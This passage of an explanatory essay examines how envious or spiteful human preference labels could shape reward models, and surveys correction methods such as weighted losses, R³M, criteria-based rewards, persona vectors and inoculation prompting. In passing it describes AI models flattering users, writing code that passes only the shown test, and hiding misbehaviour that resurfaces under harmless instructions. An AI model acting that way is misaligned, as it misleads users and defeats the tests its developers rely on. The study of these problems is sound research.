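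They also acknowledge that GPT-4's stories could have swayed the votes. GPT-4's instructions were to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a good story. Writing equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction would be one way to test this.

Envy would rarely appear on a values card, because hardly anyone considers it part of living well, but it may still have influenced the choice. The chatbot asks for something admirable behind a person's answer, so an envious person might sincerely say that she values merit, and her card would look the same as the card of someone angry about real favouritism. The researchers rely on participants meaning well, and they say the method is not suited to conflicts in which one side must lose for the other to win. Two people who each want to be the best paid on the team have that kind of conflict.

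### Approved answers

People may learn from any of these methods which answer sounds good. In Weidinger and colleagues' first four studies, participants read a description of each rule, one of which mentioned helping the "most disadvantaged". When study 5 replaced the descriptions with letters, the veil no longer had a significant effect on which rule people chose, although the bar charts still showed who would get what. The researchers suggest that people need words to reason about a principle, but participants may also have learned from the words which choice was the decent one.

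Raters also have a reason to give approved answers because they know somebody will use them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. This may help developers, who need good labels more than they need raters with good motives. If a rater enjoys a mocking response but rejects it anyway, the assistant learns from the rejection.

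The remaining envy could still affect labels where no answer is obviously the approved one. For example, the weaker of the two references for a successful employee contains nothing unkind, so a question about fairness doesn't warn an envious rater against choosing it. And if raters mostly report what the instructions seem to favour, their labels extend the developers' judgement, in Coyne's terms, and no longer provide independent evidence of what people think.

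### Loyalty and personal knowledge

An impartial question can also remove considerations that ought to affect the answer. Suppose the director promoted his nephew, and one reply helps the user file a formal complaint. The user gains 3 from the complaint and the nephew loses 5. A rater who is equally likely to be either man would lose 1 on average, so she could reject the reply even if the complaint is justified. She would also have no reason to favour the user for being the one who asked for help, although most people expect some loyalty from an adviser.

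Many people also care how each person got what they have. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that participants in distribution experiments attach much importance to the sources of income differences. This issue didn't arise in the harvesting game, because chance decided who got the dense field. In the promotion case, a developer could hide which man the rater might be but still tell her about the sales figures and the nephew. The question would then leave out her own position but keep the evidence behind a complaint of favouritism.

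Some personal knowledge is harder to put into a description. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants mentioned most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more people's judgements, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Behind a veil of ignorance, these women would have had to set aside the experience that helped them see what mattered, whereas the interview drew on it. An interview could also draw on a rater's bitter experience of losing a job to someone less qualified, which might reflect a grudge rather than knowledge.

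A direct test would randomly assign raters to answer either the usual question or "Which reply would you want if you might be either person?" If the new question reduced the share choosing mockery from 40% to 30%, a study with about 350 raters per group, each giving one label, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The same raters should also judge pairs like the two references, where neither reply is openly hostile. If they chose the mockery less often but still preferred weaker references for successful people, the new question would have led them to avoid insults without making them less envious.

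## Filtering, relabelling and reweighting during training

Some hostile labels will remain however carefully developers word their questions, and many existing datasets come from questions written without considering envy. Developers can still delete a label, reverse it or give it less weight. Some newer methods keep every label but change what the model learns from it.

### The weighted loss

Suppose a classifier estimates, for each label i, the probability pᵢ that it expresses an unwanted motive such as envy. A developer can then train the reward model to minimise

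−(1/n) Σ (1 − λpᵢ) · log σ(r(xᵢ, winner) − r(xᵢ, loser))

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that each label has weight 1 − λpᵢ instead of 1. Here λ sets the strength of the correction, with 0 giving every label full weight, and is unrelated to the λ of the drift penalty. At λ = 1, a label that is 90% likely to express envy counts a tenth as much as one that certainly doesn't. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate on average, the total weight at λ = 1 is the expected number of labels that don't express envy.

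In the promotion case, suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a put-down of the colleague and 40 prefer a kind reply. Ordinary training scores the put-down higher than the kind reply by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Suppose also that the classifier flags 40 of the 60 preferences for the put-down as certainly envious, and flags no others. The last column of the table uses the simplified model of training described earlier, with a drift penalty of 0.5.

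| Treatment of the 40 flagged labels | Weight for the put-down | Weight for the kind reply | Put-down's lead in score | Odds of a put-down after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight (λ = 0) | 60 | 40 | 0.41 | Multiplied by 2.25 |
| Half weight (λ = 0.5) | 40 | 40 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Deletion (λ = 1) | 20 | 40 | −0.69 | Divided by 4 |
| Reversal | 20 | 80 | −1.39 | Divided by 16 |

Reversing a label means swapping the winner and the loser, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals on LMArena. Setting λ to 2 would not have the same effect, because it would give each flagged label a weight of −1. The reward model's loss could then fall without limit as the two scores moved further apart.

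Real datasets rarely contain a hundred labels for one pair. A reward model generalises across similar pairs, so deleting labels on pairs about promoted colleagues may also change how it scores jokes about a successful sister or a rich neighbour.

### Choosing λ

The put-down and the kind reply tie at λ = 0.5. The put-down is ahead by 0.10 at λ = 0.4 and behind by about the same amount at λ = 0.6. The usual test on held-back labels can't be used to choose λ. It would lead to λ = 0, because a model that ranks the put-down higher agrees with 60 of these raters in 100, while one that ranks the kind reply higher agrees with only 40.

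Choosing λ therefore requires a view about how much envy should count. Hare would count envy in full (λ = 0), and Harsanyi would give it no weight (λ = 1). Russell's suggestion of "little" weight might mean λ = 0.9, which puts the put-down 0.51 behind the kind reply. Reversal goes further than any of these, because it counts a rater's wish to see the colleague mocked as a preference for kindness to him. That makes sense only if the developer has already decided that the kind reply is better, and then the rater's motive doesn't matter.

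The developer must also decide which motives to flag. Dworkin would exclude concern for the colleague as well as envy of him. If 30 of the 40 raters who chose the kind reply did so for the colleague's sake, deleting the labels motivated by envy or concern leaves 20 for the put-down and 10 for the kind reply, so the put-down leads by 0.69 in log-odds. Under those assumptions, removing every label based on feelings about other people would make the assistant more inclined to mock than removing none.

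### Methods for corrupted labels

Some methods look for bad labels without anyone having to say what is wrong with them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed one called R³M. It gives each label its own offset δᵢ, which stands for the rater's bias or mistake:

P(winner preferred to loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ)

Without a limit, the offsets could account for every label, so the training loss adds a penalty of c per unit of offset, which keeps most offsets at zero. At the optimum, a label gets a nonzero offset only when the reward model gives it a probability below 1 − c, which is 10% if c is 0.9. The offset then limits how much that label can affect the scores.

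This approach suits rare errors. If s of n labels are corrupt, the bound on the error in the learned rewards contains a term proportional to s/n. That term approaches zero as the dataset grows only if corrupt labels make up a shrinking share of it, for example 100 of the first 10,000 but only 1,000 of the first million. The term does not shrink if a steady share of raters have the same distorting motive. If a tenth of raters are envious, collecting more labels from similar people adds envy at the same rate.

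Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on simulated robots whose training labels they had deliberately corrupted. In one test they reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons. With about 6% of the labels reversed, standard training brought one robot to 94% of the performance it could achieve with the true reward, and R³M brought it to 90%. With a quarter reversed, standard training reached 9% and R³M reached 21%, so R³M undid only a small part of the damage from frequent errors of one kind.

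They also applied R³M to two real datasets without adding any errors. It gave offsets to 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 10.8% of those in a dataset of summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the language models trained on these datasets against the model they had started from, using 800 test requests for each task. The R³M version won 64.1% of comparisons for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries, against 59.9% and 57.7% for standard direct preference optimisation. Another method trained a first model and then deleted the pairs for which that model didn't clearly favour the preferred response. This worked about as well as R³M for summaries (62.6%) but worse than standard training for dialogue (55.1%).

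Neither figure for flagged labels measures envy, because an offset shows only that a label is hard to reconcile with the others. A careless click or a principled objection could equally produce one. When envy is common, the method may even discount the wrong people's labels. In the promotion example, ordinary training makes each put-down label 60% likely and each kind label 40% likely. If c is 0.55, only labels less than 45% likely get an offset, so only the kind ones do. Limiting their influence widens the put-down's lead from 0.41 to about 0.55.

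### Rewards built from named criteria

A developer who knows what the unwanted behaviour looks like can make it a separate part of the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), the reward is a weighted sum of criteria that people can read:

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + β₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each φ is a score for one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and each β is the weight given to that score. The researchers used an AI model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria. They kept 89 for their experiments, mostly ones where the replies differed enough to be informative.

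The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of candidate replies on the criteria, then read the constitution and ranked the same replies. The researchers found the weights that best predicted these rankings, which came from AI judges rather than human raters. They could then change a weight by hand, pick the highest-scoring candidate for each request under the new weights, and train the model to imitate it.

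Their experiment on sycophancy is the most relevant to envy. A model rated the same piece of writing on a five-point scale, once after the user said he liked it and once after he said he disliked it, and the researchers measured the difference. The weights fitted to Gemma's own rankings rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. With an ordinary reward model, nobody would have seen this reward for flattery without testing for it.

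Adding a penalty greatly reduced the difference in all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the penalty also reduced the difference in feedback about arguments. Some difference remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because the scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried sign constraints, which prevent desirable behaviours from having negative weights and undesirable ones from having positive weights. The rankings still determine how much each criterion counts. The results were similar to those without constraints.

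In another experiment, models recommended one of two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers biased the labels by reversing a growing share of those that went against gender stereotypes, until every label matched the stereotypes. Standard reward models learned the bias, and so did the models trained with them, which also made more stereotyped film recommendations. Recommendations changed little with the criteria-based rewards, with or without sign constraints.

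The explanation is that the criteria include treating people differently because of their sex, but not which sex benefits, so a reward made from them cannot directly express a preference for sending women to women's jobs. This result is more promising for envy than R³M's, because the method still worked when every label about jobs was biased. But the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers fitted the criteria-based rewards to the biased job labels together with unchanged rankings from their other experiments, whereas they adjusted the standard reward models using job labels alone. The unchanged rankings may account for some of the stability.

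### Could envy be a criterion?

A criterion has to describe something a grader can judge from a conversation. Gaebler and colleagues left out deliberate underperformance, for example, because a single reply can't establish it. A grader can't judge "the rater was envious" from a conversation either, but might be able to judge "belittles someone for being successful".

Their work on sycophancy suggests how to score envy. They first looked for language that praised the user, but praise may be deserved, so they had the grader obtain a new reply to the same request without the user's opinion and check whether the judgement changed. For envy, a grader could obtain a new reply to a version of the request in which the colleague did not get the promotion. If only the first reply belittles him, his success is probably the reason.

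The scoring would also have to cover polite hostility. Gaebler and colleagues had a model produce milder versions of harmful replies and gave it several examples to follow. One example changes "tell him his award wasn't impressive" to "quietly implying his success was mostly luck". The second wording does less obvious harm, but an envious person might like it just as much.

Envy and complaints about unfairness would also need separate criteria. The researchers did something similar with politics, replacing a single criterion for balance with one for left-wing arguments and one for right-wing arguments. Here, one criterion could penalise belittling the colleague and another could reward explaining why the director's decision was unfair, so a reply that did both would lose points on the first and gain points on the second.

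If belittling is the only difference between the replies in the promotion example, a sign constraint alone would produce a tie. Without the constraint, the labels would give belittling a weight of 0.41. The constraint forbids a positive weight, so the fitted weight becomes zero. Giving flagged labels half weight also produces a tie. To put the kind reply ahead, the developer has to add a penalty by hand, and the size of that penalty is a moral choice, like the value of λ.

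If the put-down is also the funnier reply, the fitted weights may reward humour instead, and the put-down will still score higher. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a bias can persist when it correlates with an allowed criterion, and that behaviour missing from the criteria can't be controlled directly. They saw a related conflict when raising the weight on helpfulness made replies more helpful but also more harmful, even on requests involving insults and psychological harm, which the training had left out.

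The experiments covered political lean, helpfulness and harm, sycophancy and gender bias, but not envy. The models learned to imitate a fixed set of replies, so it is unclear how well the criteria would work under reinforcement learning, where a model can find replies that score well without being good.

### Measuring which way a label pushes the model

Developers can also look inside the model they are training, for example with persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the idea. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in these numbers correspond to personality traits. Given a description of a trait, an automatic procedure collects activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't. It averages each group and subtracts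 the second average from the first to get the trait's persona vector. Developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far a model's activations point along its vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting some of the vector from the activations.

The same measurement could help to screen preference labels. Training makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, which suggests comparing the two:

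push towards the trait = v · (h(winner) − h(loser))

Here v is the vector for envy and h is a reply's average activation. If h is much further along v for the put-down than for the kind reply, the label probably pushes the model towards envy, whatever the rater felt. If both replies are equally envious, the label has almost no such effect and the developer can keep it unchanged. This number could replace p in the weighted loss if the developer rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The weights would then depend on a label's likely effect on the assistant rather than on a guess about the rater.

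Envy may not have its own clean direction. One project that the book describes built ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Low agreeableness is probably the closest to envy, but a disagreeable reply may simply be blunt. A vector for envy might also activate on any discussion of envy, including a sympathetic reply that helps a user get over it. Developers would have to check the vector against such replies before using it to remove labels.

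### Keeping the data but limiting the lesson

Deleting a label also removes anything else the model could have learned from it, such as people's preference for short, witty replies. Inoculation prompting keeps the example and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so the model is trained on the bad reply as a response to that request. Developers then leave out the instruction when they use the model.

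Two teams published this idea in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on other habits.

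| What the training examples taught | Instruction added during training | Result without the instruction | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, cheating on tasks, or odd tastes in art | "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Much less misbehaviour on unrelated questions | Tan and colleagues |
| Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | More correct code and less cheating | Wichers and colleagues |
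| Higher ratings for any restaurant review that mentions ambiance | Reviews that mention ambiance are more positive | Recovered most of the lost accuracy | Wichers and colleagues |
| Agreeing with the user about mathematics | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers | Wichers and colleagues |
| Rude replies to Reddit posts | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply | Less harassment | Wichers and colleagues |

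The Reddit experiment comes closest to testing put-downs. Wichers and colleagues used about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. They selected replies that were persuasive and toxic, then trained a model to write similar ones. Four of the five instructions they tried reduced harassment more than the simpler approach of training the model normally and then asking it to be respectful. These four also made the replies slightly more persuasive, although the AI judge may have found polite replies more convincing. Stronger wording worked better. An instruction to write something that would "trigger a moderation API" failed.

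Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. In support of this, they found that an instruction works only if it describes the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69 in the Reddit experiment. But small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

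Developers don't have to add the instruction to every example. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. When they trained it without any instruction, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish to the Spanish half only, the trained model reliably answered in French. A developer could therefore add "Make fun of people who are doing well" only to examples that a classifier flagged. The classifier's mistakes might do less harm than they would if the developer deleted the flagged examples. When Wichers and colleagues added their instructions to examples without the bad behaviour, performance on the main tasks did not drop significantly, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

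Both teams trained models to imitate single replies, so neither tested the method on preference labels. The obvious adaptation is to add the instruction to the request and keep both replies and the label. The label then marks the put-down as the better answer to a request for one, which is true even if the rater was envious. It is unknown whether a reward model trained on this data would stop favouring put-downs in response to ordinary requests.

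Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against the broader effects of insecure code could still misbehave when given the harmless instruction "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in the same situation and also found misbehaviour under harmless instructions. An assistant that learned from thousands of put-downs might therefore be pleasant in a developer's tests but spiteful when a company's own instructions happened to bring the habit back. Deleting the put-downs carries less risk of this, because the assistant never learns from them.

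### Filtering out feedback that could teach spite

The case for filtering is stronger if hostile labels could give an AI system a lasting wish to harm others. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider this possibility in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. They use "spite" to cover a general wish to do harm, vengefulness, and hostility towards a particular group.

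They describe four ways in which training might produce spite. First, an agent known to be spiteful may get better treatment because others believe it will fight even when doing so greatly harms itself. Second, harming others may directly improve an agent's score when developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead. In the game from *neuralFOMO*, for example, selecting for points would favour a model that chose option A, while selecting for the largest lead would favour one that chose D and hurt both players. Third, an agent may learn from people whose demonstrations or preferences are spiteful, or merely look spiteful. Finally, a harmless or slightly hostile tendency may generalise into something worse.

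Filtering preference labels mainly addresses the third way. For the others, Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for their own results rather than their rank, replacing games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and searching for situations that bring out spite so that developers can penalise it. They also note that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict. A rater might similarly prefer the put-down because she assumes the user can rise only if his colleague falls. A filter for envy could miss her label, even though a model might learn the same thing from it as from an envious one.

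Nobody has shown that labels like hers make a model spiteful. The best reason to take the idea seriously is Tan and colleagues' finding that training GPT-4.1 on odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, made it misbehave more on unrelated questions. If a harmless taste in music can do this, a taste for humiliating people might too. But the experiment used examples chosen to show one trait, and ordinary preference data contains many others.

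A filter would also have to distinguish spite from justified punishment. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, since a system that never does so can't deter anyone. An agent that punishes to deter others has no reason to do it in secret or when nobody will meet the offender again, but a vengeful one does. Developers could test for this difference in a trained model, but it is hard to find in data about people. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take revenge in ways that don't deter. In the promotion case, a reply that exposes the director's favouritism might discourage him from repeating it. A reply that mocks the nephew he promoted probably wouldn't, but a rater angry about the favouritism could like both replies.

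An AI system without spite may also be easier to exploit. Suppose two AI systems must divide ten units of some resource. A fight would destroy four units and give the winner the other six. The stronger system wins 70% of the time, so it can expect 4.2 units from a fight and its rival 1.8. Without spite, it should accept any offer above 4.2. Now suppose it is spiteful, and each unit its rival gets counts as a loss of 0.3 units. A fight is then worth 4.2 − 0.3 × 1.8 = 3.66 to it, while an even split is worth 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5, so it would rather fight than accept half. It will settle only for about 5.1 units or more, and a rival that knows this has to offer that much to avoid a fight. Removing the spite could therefore leave the stronger system with nearly one unit less.

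Macé and colleagues reply that this drawback arises only if the rival learns about the change and adjusts its offer. The rival may not know what the system wants, or may have committed to an offer in advance. If it offers an even split regardless, removing the spite prevents a fight that would destroy four units. They add that reducing spite probably matters most when developers have otherwise failed to give an AI system good goals, and in that case people have less reason to want it to bargain well. Overall, they consider it "moderately more likely" that reducing spite would do good than harm.

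They are not confident that developers can reduce spite in such a system at all. Filtering would help only if motives formed early in training predictably influence the system's final goals, or if those goals closely follow what the training rewarded. The first part of their reply also becomes weaker if developers publish how they train their models, because a company that announced it had removed spiteful labels would be telling its rivals that its assistant is less likely to fight over a bad offer.

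## Which legitimate values are lost

A developer who filters out envy will usually want to keep complaints about unfairness, but either one may lead to the same preference label. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes envy from resentment, the feeling behind such complaints. He defines envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even when their being better off takes nothing from us. An envious person would give something up to bring down people who are better off. We can explain envy without a moral principle, by saying that someone else's good fortune makes the envier's own life look worse to him. Resentment includes a moral complaint, and Rawls expects anyone who makes one to be prepared to show which institutions are unjust or who did wrong.

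Because talk of justice can mask envy, Rawls adds a test of sincerity, which is whether the person applies her principle to cases that don't involve her or, ideally, to cases where she would lose by it. Suppose a rater says she chose the mocking reply in the promotion case because the colleague was the director's nephew. A developer could then show her a request from a user who got his own job through an uncle, or ask about a scheme that once helped her own family. If she objects only when a rival benefits, favouritism probably isn't her real objection. The test needs several answers from each rater, which most datasets can't supply.

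### Envy that people can't be blamed for

Rawls calls envy excusable when a person has so much less than others that the gap wounds his self-respect, and it would be unreasonable to expect him not to feel bitter. Such people can also resent being *made* envious, if society permits gaps that nobody could bear calmly. A single preference label could then reflect both envy and a justified complaint, and no filter could remove the envy without also removing the complaint.

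Rawls argues that hostile outbreaks of envy are more likely when people doubt their own worth, when daily life often reminds them painfully of the gap between themselves and those who have more, and when they see no constructive way to improve their position. He thinks a just society would ease all three conditions and so would not produce much excusable envy. Developers can't apply this conclusion to their raters, who live in existing societies. Rawls also writes mainly about envy between classes. He says less about envy between rivals, such as the two men in the promotion case, and thinks it may exist in any society.

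Some philosophers go further and find moral worth in envy itself. Marguerite La Caze defends "righteous envy", which responds to advantages that people don't deserve. *The Moral Value of Envy* (Thomason, 2015) describes La Caze's example of a student who envies a classmate for being the teacher's favourite. La Caze thinks that people who cannot feel envy must have difficulty recognising injustice.

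Thomason replies that a person who can feel resentment would recognise the injustice without envy. Van Hooft (2002), in *La caze on envy and resentment*, objects that judging a benefit to be unjust should change what we feel about it, and sees nothing admirable in still feeling envy afterwards. Adam Smith would not have called the student envious, because his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, limits envy to dislike of people who are "really entitled" to their superiority. A developer has to choose a definition of envy before training a classifier. If half the people who label the classifier's examples follow La Caze and the other half follow Smith, they will disagree about whether the student is envious even when they agree about everything she feels.

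Thomason's own defence of envy doesn't depend on injustice. She imagines sulking at a neighbour's beautiful garden. She argues that we envy people for things that belong to the life we want, and that someone who felt no pain at seeing others enjoy those things would not really value them. In her view, the wish to see the garden ruined is a way of coping with envy, not part of it. Disappointment couldn't replace envy, because we feel disappointment about things we would merely like to have.

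This last step is doubtful. A violinist who has trained for years and fails an audition may be devastated without begrudging the winner the seat, and nobody would take her lack of envy as a sign that she didn't care about music. Even if Thomason is right, her argument defends being prone to envy, and she says that not every episode of envy is good. A developer could accept her argument and still discard labels in which envy led someone to choose a mocking response.

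In *Envy as a Civic Emotion*, Protasi proposes fighting malicious envy with a socially productive kind. She rejects La Caze's account but thinks that envy between individuals can still matter politically. A teenager may envy richer friends for educational opportunities that she can't have, and her envy is relevant when we ask whether the policies behind that difference are just. But in *The Value of Envy* (2021), Protasi treats spiteful envy as bad both morally and for the envier, and aggressive envy as morally bad but not bad for the envier.

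Rawls, too, recognises an "emulative" envy that moves people to work for what others have. In the promotion case, a rater who feels this envy would choose the helpful reply. A filter that detected envy as her motive would delete her label, even though she chose the better reply and her envy did no harm.

### Fairness, punishment, solidarity and self-respect

Rawls gives an example of how outsiders can mistake a demand for fairness for envy. Peasants in a poor society may believe that total wealth is fixed, so that one person's gain is another's loss. On that belief, justice would require equal shares. Their hostility to a neighbour who prospers may then be resentment at a perceived injustice, justified or not, even if observers describe it as envy. An office with one promotion a year is more like the peasants' village than a growing economy, because the colleague's promotion meant the user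 could not have it. A rater who is hostile to the colleague may be responding to that.

Deserved punishment is harder to protect, because the person who wants it does want somebody to be worse off. Suppose a tenant asks for help with a landlord who has kept several tenants' deposits. One reply explains how to recover the money, and the other also explains how to get the landlord fined. A rater may choose the second because she thinks he deserves the fine, even if it deters nobody and the tenant gains nothing from it. Whether this is justice or spite depends on whether deserving punishment is a good reason to be punished, which philosophers dispute. A developer who classes every such label as spite assumes that it is not. A model trained without any such labels might also advise people to put up with cheats, although students in all 16 cities of the experiment described earlier paid to punish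 freeloaders.

Raters who have nothing to envy can still give hostile labels out of solidarity. A well-paid rater may prefer a reply that helps a warehouse worker organise colleagues to refuse overtime until the company shares out a manager's bonus. She isn't comparing the manager with herself, so her choice doesn't fit Rawls's definition of envy. But the reply says that someone has too much and should have less, and a classifier that reads only the text would have trouble telling it from an envious reply.

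The effect on self-respect would appear in the assistant's answers to envious people. Suppose a woman writes that she can't bear to visit her sister's new house. The assistant could tell her to be happy for her sister and think of what she does have. Or it could say that the visit must hurt after years of failing to get a mortgage, and ask what she wants for her own home. A rater who has felt the same way may choose the second reply because she remembers how little the first kind helped. Her envy, or her memory of it, has made her a better judge. A filter might remove her label because the reply she chose discusses envy at length without condemning it, and the assistant would learn to scold people for feeling envious.

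### The arithmetic of an imperfect filter

Even a fairly accurate classifier would remove many legitimate labels if envy is rare. Suppose that 3,000 labels out of 100,000 express envy, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would remove 2,700 envious labels and 9,700 legitimate ones, so 78% of the labels it removed would be legitimate.

The 3% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many preference labels express envy. The table shows the same classifier under three assumptions.

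| Assumed share of labels that express envy | Envious labels removed | Other labels removed | Legitimate share of what is removed | Envious share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 9,700 | 78% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 31% | 2.7% |

If 20% of the labels are envious, most of those the filter removes are envious too, and the case for using it is much stronger. In the earlier one-sided experiments, at most 15.5% of people destroyed a stranger's money. A preference label rarely gives the rater a chance to hurt anyone directly, and most requests don't concern a successful person. So 20% seems too high for a whole dataset, though it might be right for complaints about colleagues.

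If envy accounts for 3% of labels, the classifier could mistakenly flag no more than 2.8% of legitimate labels for half of its removals to be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, it could flag only about 0.3%, which would be hard to achieve for any judgement of motive from text. A developer can increase the share of correct removals by applying the filter only to requests where someone is doing better than the user, since envy should be more common there, but this also concentrates the mistakes on labels about inequality.

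The damage depends on which labels the filter removes. A developer with 100,000 labels may lose little if the filter removes 9,700 at random, because the remaining labels would teach the model much the same things. The damage would be greater if the filter removed most of the labels that expressed a particular value.

### Why complaints about unequal treatment would suffer most

A classifier trained to detect envy would probably rely on signs that somebody is better off than the speaker, that the speaker minds, and that the chosen reply is harsh toward the better-off person. An honest complaint about unequal pay has all three, so the classifier could mislabel it as envy. It will rarely mislabel a complaint with none of these signs, such as one about a broken printer.

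Suppose that 5,000 of the 97,000 legitimate labels are about unequal treatment. If the classifier wrongly flagged 60% of these and 7.3% of the rest, the developer would still see an overall error rate of 10%. But only 2,000 of the labels about unequal treatment would remain, while the whole dataset would shrink by only about an eighth.

The classifier's labellers could add to the problem. Rawls discusses conservative writers who attribute modern demands for equality to envy, and a labeller who agrees with them might mark any complaint about executive pay as envious. Rawls thinks such writers would first have to show that the equality demanded is unjust and would leave everyone worse off, including those with least. *The Value of Envy*, an article that shares its title with Protasi's chapter, warns that popular and religious prejudices may have led psychologists to look for evidence that envy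 is bad and to neglect its other forms. A classifier trained on labels from people with the same prejudices would repeat their judgements at scale.

A filter for envy would also treat the two sides of an inequality differently. Rawls points out that people who are better off can have the opposite vice. They may begrudge others the gains that would make them equal, and give something up to stay ahead. A manager who prefers a reply that talks an employee out of asking for a rise may have this motive. Because he is better off, a filter for envy would keep his label, but it might remove the label of an employee who preferred a reply that criticised the manager's pay. Rawls observes that each side can accuse the other of such motives, and that neither accusation is credible until somebody has examined what the people involved sincerely believe about justice.

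Mistakes of this kind can also decide which reply wins. Suppose six raters in ten prefer a reply that protests against favouritism and four prefer a bland one. If the filter wrongly removes three of the six, ordinary reward training moves the protest's reward from 0.41 above the bland reply's to 0.29 below it. Many developers take a majority vote before training, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and this makes the effect larger. The vote would turn three against four into a win for the bland reply, with no sign that the raters had been divided.

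Halpern and colleagues add that reward learning already tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some strongly support and others strongly dislike. A forceful complaint about injustice often divides people in this way, so it may start at a disadvantage before any filter is applied.

### What happens when developers drop raters or disagreements

No study has measured what an envy filter does to legitimate values. A few have measured the effects of selecting raters or labels for other reasons, and they show that an apparently neutral rule can skew the results.

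Ghafouri and colleagues tested a rule that excludes inconsistent raters. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people had rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Some gave very different ratings to requests that meant nearly the same thing. One person rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Excluding the highly inconsistent raters, which sounds like ordinary quality control, reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

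The raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to predict who would be excluded. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. The stricter verdicts may be more accurate, if careless people tend to overlook harm. But some of the excluded raters may have been weighing details that the others ignored. In a complaint about a promotion, one sentence about sales figures can change whether hostility is fair, and a check for similar answers to similar requests might penalise the raters who noticed that sentence.

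Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Each person read five replies that a language model without safety filtering had given to requests about gender, and rated them on toxicity and four other qualities. When several people rated the same reply, they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then built five versions of the toxicity data, each handling the disagreement differently, and used them to train seven language models with direct preference optimisation.

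| How the researchers handled disagreement | Average change in the models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Kept only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 50% more than training on the majority's rating, and six times as much as training only on replies that raters agreed about. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that removing it suppresses minority views. The amount of data may explain part of the result, because if raters disagreed about 85% of the 1,761 replies, requiring agreement would leave only about 260 to train on. The difference between averaging and majority voting is better evidence, because both methods give each reply at most one rating, although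 majority voting may have dropped replies without a clear majority. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, and its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time.

The same study shows that it matters whose labels a filter removes. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's. If an envy filter flagged one group's labels more often than another's, perhaps because that group had more to complain about, the trained model would shift towards the other group's standards. This could happen even if nobody intended it and both groups were equally envious.

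In a third study, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 short answers from people in 75 countries who had been asked to say in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Only 12% asked for equality or social justice, including fair treatment and freedom from discrimination. Guardrails were mentioned by 11%, of whom about two-thirds wanted them and nearly a quarter objected to them.

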